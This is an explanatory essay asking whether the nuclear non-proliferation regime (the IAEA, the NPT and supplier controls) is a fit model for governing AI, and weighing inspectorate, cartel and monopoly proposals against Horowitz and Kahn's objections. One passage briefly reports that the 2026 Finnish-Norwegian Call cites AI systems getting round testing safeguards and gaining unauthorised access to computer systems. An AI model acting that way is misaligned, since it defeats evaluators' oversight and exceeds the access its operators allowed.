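# Does nuclear non-proliferation fit AI? Excludability, general-purpose use and strategic value

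## How nuclear non-proliferation works, and what AI is made from

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to limit how many states have nuclear weapons. Governments pursue it through treaties, inspections and agreements among suppliers, which together form the non-proliferation regime. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Political leaders, researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed a similar regime for artificial intelligence. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. The security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in 2025 that AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make the model unworkable.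 Whether they are right depends on what a bomb requires, how well governments have withheld it, and what goes into an AI model.

### From ore to bomb material

A nuclear bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits an atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more atoms. Very few materials can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. Bomb-makers have relied on two, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which are usually called fissile material.

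Uranium is roughly as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and mines on several continents produce it, so getting ore is no great obstacle to building a bomb. But about 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, a variant (isotope) that cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, which can. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them using the slight difference in their mass. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin at enormous speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the centre, which is very slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. Each pass enriches the gas so little that a plant needs hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in a chain, and cylinders that survive those speeds are hard to make.

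Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons grade is about 90%. The same machines can produce both, and the gap is smaller than the percentages suggest because most of the uranium-238 is removed early in enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4.5% enrichment there are 21 for every atom of uranium-235, at 60% there are two for every three, and at 90% there is one for every nine. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already removed about 85% of the uranium-238, and at 60% less than 1% of it remains.

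Plutonium, the other route to a bomb, hardly exists in nature. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days, so every uranium-fuelled reactor breeds some. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. This is the hard part, because the fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind thick shielding.

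Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the steps that governments try to watch. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear-weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, recounts in the magazine Asterisk that the knowledge of how to build a bomb spread long ago. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material in a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb: 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

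### The parts of the regime

The United States proposed international oversight of atomic energy soon after the Second World War, but the plan had little chance once the Cold War began. Washington then turned to something closer to a trade, sharing civilian nuclear technology abroad under a programme called Atoms for Peace, and the IAEA developed alongside it. The agency's founding Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), took effect on 29 July 1957. It gave the agency two aims, to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its own assistance served no military purpose. The agency's inspections, which the Statute calls safeguards, covered only what it had supplied or arranged, unless governments asked it to inspect more.

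The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned the request into an obligation for most of the world. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them, on condition that they did not help others to get them. Every other member had to forgo the bomb and accept safeguards. In exchange, the non-nuclear members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, with no timetable, that the nuclear powers would "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament. France and China stayed out until 1992, and Robichaud likens the treaty in its early years to "a white picket fence", more signal than barrier. The treaty now has 191 parties.

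Each non-nuclear member signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material on its territory. The state declares what it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration by counting, measuring and sampling. These checks are good at catching a government that takes material out of a declared plant, but poor at catching one that builds a second, undeclared plant. Iraq did roughly that while it was a treaty member under regular inspection, and the world learned the extent of its weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors also discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that requires a state to provide more information and admit inspectors at short notice, including to places it has not declared as nuclear. The protocol binds only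 the governments that accept it, and about 140 had done so when Robichaud wrote in 2023.

Another gap was in trade. In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research. The main exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed the London Club, later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for sensitive exports. The guidelines are voluntary, but members enforce them through their own export-control laws, which require a company to get a government licence before it ships the goods.

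Enforcement passes quickly from the IAEA to the United Nations Security Council. If the agency's board of 35 governments finds a state in non-compliance, the Statute requires it to report the matter to the Council, though the board decides when a violation has become serious enough. A binding Council decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, as ABP Live's opinion piece *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains. The five permanent members are also the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises. Some governments have acted without waiting for the Council. Israel, for example, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

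### The record

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might obtain military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. The scholar Moeed Yusuf surveyed forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 and found that the great majority treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). South Africa, the only country to have built its own bombs and then given them up, dismantled its six in 1989.

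The more specific forecast behind Kennedy's figure was more accurate than the figure itself. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four eventually did. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not, though all four had the industry for it. McNamara also expected many more countries to follow as costs fell, but only Pakistan and North Korea did.

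How much of this the regime achieved is disputed. Robichaud attributes most of it to choice. He argues that countries of modest means could have built a bomb with enough determination, but most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. American and Soviet protection made a bomb less valuable to their allies, inspections and the threat of sanctions made getting one harder and riskier, and in time a norm against acquiring one took hold. The pessimists of the 1960s also assumed that any country able to build the bomb would do so, as the British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960. That mistaken assumption explains part of the gap between forecast and outcome, but nobody can tell how much, because nobody can observe the same period without the treaty. Still, if Robichaud is right, control over material mostly delayed countries and made the bomb harder to get, and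 political decisions determined the rest. That matters for anyone who wants to copy the regime, because inspections and export lists are easier to copy than the political conditions.

Non-proliferation has also failed at times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so their bombs did not violate it. Pakistan's case most weakened the idea that suppliers can keep enrichment technology to themselves. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took home centrifuge designs and knowledge of who made the parts. Pakistan then bought components from firms in Europe and elsewhere, many of them below the threshold of export rules, and tested its first weapons in 1998. By then Khan was running his own business, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen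 and workshops in several countries. Libya also received a weapon design. The network collapsed after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003.

Robichaud argues in the regime's favour that the controls held up "surprisingly well" even against Khan. Libya's experience supports this, since it had crates of parts but never got a working enrichment plant. Iran's is harder to reconcile with his view, because its first centrifuges derived from Khan's designs and its engineers learned to build and improve them.

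North Korea is so far the only state to have joined the treaty and later built a nuclear weapon. It joined in 1985, and inspectors found in 1992 that its declared plutonium did not match their samples. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal during negotiations, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows any member to leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

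### Iran and the treaty in late 2026

Iran may become the second. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. A second war followed in February 2026. Iran has since refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. The only facility they have inspected since June 2025 is the Bushehr power plant, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report on the agency's confidential November findings.

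The IAEA estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At that level, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. This is just over ten significant quantities, hence the frequent figure of ten potential bombs. Inspectors should verify such material every month but have not done so for well over a year. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes, but it cannot check. It also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran announced just before the bombing. In November, the agency told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use.

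On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral since 2006. After the 2006 referral, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the United States threatens further attacks.

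Iran is now debating whether to stay in the treaty. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that a growing number of officials favour withdrawal, though he also quotes the foreign minister's statement of 1 November that Iran remains a member and upholds its commitments. Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profil*, writes that by 23 November a member of parliament was saying that bills to leave were already before parliament. The treaty's other members cannot present a united front. Their review conference in May ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

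It matters for the comparison with AI that monitoring in Iran failed because inspectors lost access, not because they couldn't measure the enriched stock. While they had access, they could measure it to a tenth of a kilogram. The governments that could restore access disagree about whether and how to try.

### What goes into an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. To train it, a developer feeds it data, mostly text, computer code and images, and has it predict what comes next. A program compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Further rounds of training then reward the model for useful answers and for solving problems.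 The algorithms are the design of the function and the method for adjusting its weights. They exist as code, published papers and engineers' know-how. They keep improving, so a given amount of computing power yields a better model each year, which researchers call a rise in algorithmic efficiency.

The physical input is computing power, or compute, which comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion fragments therefore needs 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 of them would finish in about 17 days. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, take far more. In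 2023, Robichaud suggested compute as a candidate for AI's equivalent of enriched uranium, since an outsider can locate and observe a large cluster of chips. He added that it is hard to tell from outside whether the cluster is being used for good or harm.

Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it. The same rule of thumb gives two operations per weight for each fragment the model produces, so a single server with several such chips can run the 100-billion-weight model for a few users. Serving millions of people takes whole data centres. Getting the best answers increasingly does too, because models do better on hard problems when they work through many intermediate steps first. The weights are just a file. At two bytes each, the example model's weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Some developers keep that file secret and sell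 access to the model over the internet. Others publish it for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Once other people have copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

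## What an IAEA for AI would do, and the argument against it

Different bodies handle different parts of nuclear governance. The IAEA publishes standards and sends inspectors, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates limits on exports. In 1946 the United States proposed a far stronger body, an international authority that would itself run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Someone who calls for "an IAEA for AI" may have any of these in mind, and an objection that rules out one may not apply to another.

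### Four meanings of the phrase

The mildest version of an IAEA for AI would set standards and share benefits. The IAEA issues safety standards for reactors and radioactive sources, trains regulators, and helps poorer countries use radiation in medicine and farming. Governments can mostly ignore the standards, except in projects the agency supports. An AI equivalent would publish methods for testing models, collect accident reports, and lend expertise to countries that have little. It would need money and credibility, but not the power to inspect sites or block sales.

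An inspectorate would need that power, or at least an invitation, to examine training runs inside AI companies and test models before release. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues for a modest start. He observes that the UN's work on AI concerns how countries receive the technology, and that the UN has no technical staff in the places that produce it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test leading models under voluntary agreements with developers. Accascina wants the UN to set up a small evaluation unit and invite the companies to extend those agreements to it. In return, the companies would get a safety credential recognised outside Britain and the US.

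Accascina admits that the United States and China, where most frontier development happens, show little interest in this. He replies that Washington and Moscow looked just as unwilling in 1953, four years before the IAEA was founded. But the precedent is weaker than he suggests, because neither the agency's Statute nor the later Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged Washington or Moscow to open its own nuclear programme. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors, and keep them out of their weapons programmes. An inspectorate for AI would have to start with the countries that are ahead, which the IAEA has never managed to do.

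In a suppliers' cartel, by contrast, the producers of some necessary input agree to sell it only to approved buyers. For AI the obvious candidate is advanced chips, and the United States already refuses to sell its best ones to China. To turn this policy into a cartel, it would need the other countries in the supply chain to apply the same rules. A cartel is easier to start than an inspectorate because it does not need the consent of the countries it excludes. But because those countries have not agreed to the restrictions, they have a strong incentive to find another supplier or become one.

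The strongest arrangement is an international monopoly, in which one body does the dangerous work on everyone's behalf and no government or company may do it alone. The idea dates from early 1946, when a US government committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, asked a panel of advisers how the world could control atomic energy. The panel, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone would work. If governments could build their own enrichment plants, each would suspect the others of preparing bombs, and inspectors would have to judge what each lawful plant was for. The panel proposed to hand uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production to an international authority. Any such plant run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

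Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy the bombs first and would not surrender its veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The AI counterpart would be a single international laboratory and a ban on training the most capable models anywhere else.

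### What the proposals ask for

OpenAI's statement of May 2023 mostly describes an inspectorate. The company's founders wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. The founders did not propose denying chips to anyone. Companies and open-source developers below the threshold would be free of this kind of regulation. The founders also raised the possibility that governments could set up a joint project and merge the leading efforts into it, which is close to Baruch's monopoly.

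Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the idea in February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi, where he called for a body similar to the IAEA to coordinate risk assessment and transparency in the development of powerful systems (Kalak, 2026, *Sam Altman called for the creation of an "IAEA for artificial intelligence"*). Coordinating assessments is a smaller job than inspecting and restricting, and a standards body could do much of it. Altman also warned that centralising the technology in one company or country could be disastrous. That warning fits awkwardly with the joint project of 2023, even though an international laboratory would belong to no single country. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also held up the IAEA as a guiding example.

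The most prominent proposal from governments is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, launched it on 21 September. They cite recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The leaders make three requests:

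1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

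Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Call at its launch. They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and ministers from Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. No leader from the United States, China, Britain or France signed (Hindustan Times, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the initiative and endorsed exploring an institution with those three functions. The Call is not binding, and it leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds.

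Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The comparison best fits the institution's work on standards. The second request also resembles the bargain behind the nuclear treaty, because it includes help for countries that lack the technology. "Enable verification" is vaguer and could mean inspectors with a right of entry, or just agreed methods that governments use to check one another. The first request calls for mandatory testing, but the leaders address it to companies and do not say who would compel them. Nothing in the Call resembles a cartel, which exists to maintain a gap between countries. The signatories want stronger oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

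The missing signatures would matter most for an inspectorate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could work without France and China at first because the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated and backed it. The Call has no such sponsor among the countries that train most frontier models. Its signatories could set up a standards body on their own, but they could not send inspectors into American or Chinese laboratories.

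### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China instead held their first bilateral dialogue on AI in September, within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

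The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, giving the American agenda in November, expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. China's public summary mentioned neither topic. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

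Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

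So far the US-China talks are closer to a crisis hotline than to any version of the IAEA. A hotline is useful, and Washington and Moscow had one long before they let each other inspect their missiles. But on the Shenzhen trip Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent. Of the four arrangements, Washington comes closest to practising the cartel, though mostly alone and against China, the other party to the talks.

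### An Oxford comparison

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), a study from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares three of the stronger options after explaining why weaker measures are inadequate. Self-regulation below the level of the state fails when someone gains more from a harmful action than they lose through other people's disapproval, and Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager expect AI to offer such gains. National standards are promising for governing how people deploy AI, but they work less well when countries race, since each has a reason to loosen its own rules.

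The first international arrangement they consider is NPT+, a non-proliferation regime combined with norms about how those who have the technology may use it. They find that no other multilateral option for powerful military technology has a strong historical precedent, and conclude that NPT+ may be a necessary foundation. But they warn that AI's characteristics may make such a regime less effective than it was for nuclear weapons.

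Verified restrictions on developing and using AI would address more of the risks, because they would also bind the leading powers. But Emery-Xu and colleagues say that some of the difficulties of verification may have no technical solution. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If states give up a weapon only when they have a substitute, the Call faces a problem that better monitoring equipment would not solve.

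The last candidate is an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials favoured in the early nuclear era. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it deserves another look because it would need less intrusive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. The Acheson committee's advisers had seen the same advantage. If nobody outside the authority may train a frontier model, inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is doing so. Under verified limits, they must also find out what kind of model it is and whether the developer is following the rules. But the Baruch Plan failed over sovereignty, even though only one country had the technology to hand over in 1946.

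The study concludes that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible, and that governments should meanwhile adopt policies that would be useful under any of them.

### Horowitz and Kahn's argument

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn are less patient with the nuclear model. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, they name three differences between AI and nuclear technology: how widely people use it, whether anyone can withhold its inputs, and how its strategic value works. Getting from those differences to a conclusion about an IAEA takes some further steps, which are also in the essay. Set out in order, the argument is this:

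1. The non-proliferation regime is essentially an export cartel. It lets some countries have nuclear material for energy and denies it to others that want weapons.
2. An export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.
3. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition. No input to AI does, and the nearest candidate, advanced chips, falls short.
4. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial and other non-weapon uses. The nuclear regime rested on a global consensus about one specific, destructive use, and AI has no counterpart to it.
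5. Even a crude first bomb transforms a country's position, so nuclear weapons have binary value. AI's value is continuous, since it depends on how well a system performs, and models somewhat behind the best are already useful.
6. Existing institutions already govern almost every field in which companies and governments might apply AI.
7. Therefore a regime on the nuclear model is unlikely to succeed, and work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time and energy away from more practical measures.

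The argument depends heavily on describing the non-proliferation regime as a cartel. That description fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group quite well but the IAEA badly, since the agency's inspectors count and measure nuclear material and do not decide who may buy it. If an "IAEA for AI" means an inspectorate or a standards body, the requirement that a cartel control something scarce does not apply to it directly.

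If the inputs to AI are not excludable, a cartel would therefore fail, but a standards body would be unaffected. An international laboratory could not keep a monopoly either, because rivals could assemble the same inputs elsewhere. An inspectorate would be affected only indirectly. Inspectors need an input they can observe, but it does not have to be scarce. A large data centre is visible even if anyone with the money can build one. However, the nuclear treaty could offer civilian technology in return for inspections. If nobody can withhold AI technology, the organisers of an AI inspectorate would have to offer something else.

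It is also unclear how much excludability a cartel needs. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give the controlling country time before its competitors catch up, but reject the hope of keeping the technology from them permanently. Yet on Carl Robichaud's account, nuclear controls also worked mostly by delay. A chip cartel is therefore better judged by how long the delay would last and what governments could do with it.

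AI's general-purpose use counts most heavily against arrangements that deny access to it. A cartel that keeps chips from a country keeps them from its hospitals and banks as well as its army, and a monopoly over AI in general would be absurd. The OpenAI proposal of 2023 escapes part of this objection because it covers only projects above a high threshold. Horowitz and Kahn reply that if freely available models that trail the leaders are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, policing the few companies at the cutting edge would leave most consequential uses unregulated. Because the disagreement is about where the danger lies, their reply should convince someone who fears what ordinary criminals or armies will do with last year's models, but not someone who chiefly fears what the most capable system might do, as OpenAI's founders said they did.

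It is harder to say what a regime would prohibit if AI's strategic value isn't binary. The IAEA can count nuclear material in "significant quantities" because having a bomb differs so sharply from not having one. Inspectors, a cartel and a monopoly would all need a comparable line for AI, and so would the Call's institution, which is supposed to convene states when models cross a threshold. If capability rises smoothly, any line is partly arbitrary and a country just below it gives up little. This is less of a problem for a standards body, which can issue graded rules. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might have binary value if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The OpenAI proposal was explicitly about superintelligence, so this exception covers it.

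If an "IAEA for AI" means a new standards body, only the premise about existing institutions counts against it, and only because the new body would duplicate work. Horowitz and Kahn's own models for AI governance include two international standards bodies, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. The leaders behind the Call also want to build on existing mechanisms. In this sense of the phrase, the two camps are closer than the essay's title suggests, but they disagree about whether AI needs its own institution. The claim that one effort takes time from the other is plausible for a small ministry, though governments have run the IAEA and the aviation body side by side since 1957.

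These premises count less against an inspectorate for the largest projects than against a cartel or a monopoly. To rule it out, a critic would have to show that inspectors could not do their job. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, made that argument to the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026. He said an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification is technically almost impossible: developers may keep advanced work secret, the technology has a great many users, and people can build it into all sorts of systems. But he was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, and to verify a ban inspectors would have to establish that nobody anywhere is breaking it. The number of users makes it very hard to police what people do with AI, but it matters much less to inspectors who only watch a few very large training runs. Secrecy is the harder problem for them.

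## General-purpose technology: controlling something used everywhere

Horowitz and Kahn's first objection to the nuclear model, in their AI Frontiers essay, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, a term from economics. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; final journal version 1995) defines such a technology by three characteristics: it spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Jovanovic and Rousseau, restating these criteria, explain that continued improvement keeps lowering the technology's cost to users. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity and semiconductors among the historical examples.

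A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, which is a much weaker condition than being general-purpose. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. Armoured vehicles, for example, can carry valuables as well as soldiers. But an economy could manage without armoured vehicles, which is not true of a general-purpose technology such as the electric motor.

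Nuclear fission is dual-use but hardly general-purpose. Its main civilian product is electricity, and reactors supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Their output of 2,702 terawatt-hours was a record, but their share was down from about 17% in the mid-1990s. The association is an industry body, but figures in the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) imply the same share, with renewables and nuclear power together supplying 43% and renewables alone 34%. A country can also get its electricity without reactors, as Germany has done since closing all of its own.

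AI improves quickly and already prompts inventions in other fields, so the criterion for a general-purpose technology that it least clearly meets is widespread use. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (discussed in Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026, and economist Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Calling AI general-purpose is therefore partly a forecast. That forecast matters to governments as much as the present figures, because they will judge a treaty by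 the uses they expect.

### Why breadth makes control harder

Breadth doesn't stop governments from regulating a technology. They regulate electricity, and it is everywhere. The trouble is specific to a non-proliferation regime, which keeps some countries from having the technology at all. Spelled out, the argument from generality is this:

1. A country that cannot have a technology loses every use for which it has no good substitute. A general-purpose technology has a great many such uses.
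2. A rule could avoid most of this cost by restricting only the military uses. But military and civilian AI look alike and are often the same system, so a rule that restricts one tends to restrict the other.
3. The Non-Proliferation Treaty won consent partly by offering help with civilian nuclear power. That trade works when a country can give up the dangerous use and keep the peaceful ones. With AI, the country would have to give up some of the very benefits it was supposed to receive.
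4. Few governments would therefore accept the restriction, and those that did would have strong reasons to evade it.

People often contrast AI with nuclear power to argue that AI's peaceful and harmful uses look alike. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear work, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. They find no such line in AI, where a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

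They are right about AI, but they overstate how different nuclear technology is. Vaynman and Volpe class it as a technology whose military use is hard to tell apart from its civilian use, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. They quote a 1963 US intelligence estimate, in which the early stages of the plutonium route are "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

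In practice, agreements are what make the line between civilian and military nuclear programs firm. Klyman and Piliero describe American arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. A government that has agreed to this has no innocent explanation for a hall full of centrifuges. The lack of a natural line in AI therefore doesn't rule one out, but someone would have to negotiate it.

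### Detection and disclosure

Governments accepted nuclear inspections even though the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology look alike. Vaynman and Volpe have tried to explain why, and their theory also explains why they expect AI to be different. An arms control agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue that how hard this is depends on two properties of the technology.

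One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. They judge it by how different the military and civilian versions look, whether developers build them differently, whether owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

The other property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe adapted this measure from economists' work on general-purpose technologies, borrowing breadth of use and the cost of adding another use. High integration makes inspection dangerous for the country that allows it. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones may also learn how the country would mass-produce every other kind of drone in a war.

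Together the two properties give four situations:

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Technology itself poses few obstacles (long-range rockets since 1970) | Close inspection necessary, but tolerable (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | Close inspection risky, but mostly unnecessary (warships, aircraft) | Close inspection both necessary and intolerable, a "dead zone" (satellites since 1970, cyber weapons) |

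States could tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear technology is separate from almost all other technology. An inspector at a power reactor learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but the secrets they feared losing were nuclear.

Arms control in space became harder as satellites lost that isolation. In 1967, when satellites were few and easy to identify, the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and saw no need for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and commercial firms depended on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. Three rounds of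 talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might disclose too much.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. They judged that 23 cases supported the theory strongly, one supported it moderately, and five neither supported nor contradicted it. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the same two people classified the technologies and judged whether each case supported the theory. Also, only five cases fall in the dead zone, and for one of these, motor vehicles, they list no proposed agreement that failed.

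Chemistry is a harder case for Vaynman and Volpe. The civilian economy uses chemicals everywhere, and a plant's products can be hard to tell from the makings of a weapon, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection system. They attribute this to the narrow role of chemical weapons in armed forces. But they say biological weapons have the same narrow role, and they give modern biotechnology the same scores as chemistry. They still put biotechnology in the dead zone, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verification. Something other than their two properties must explain why only the chemical treaty has inspections.

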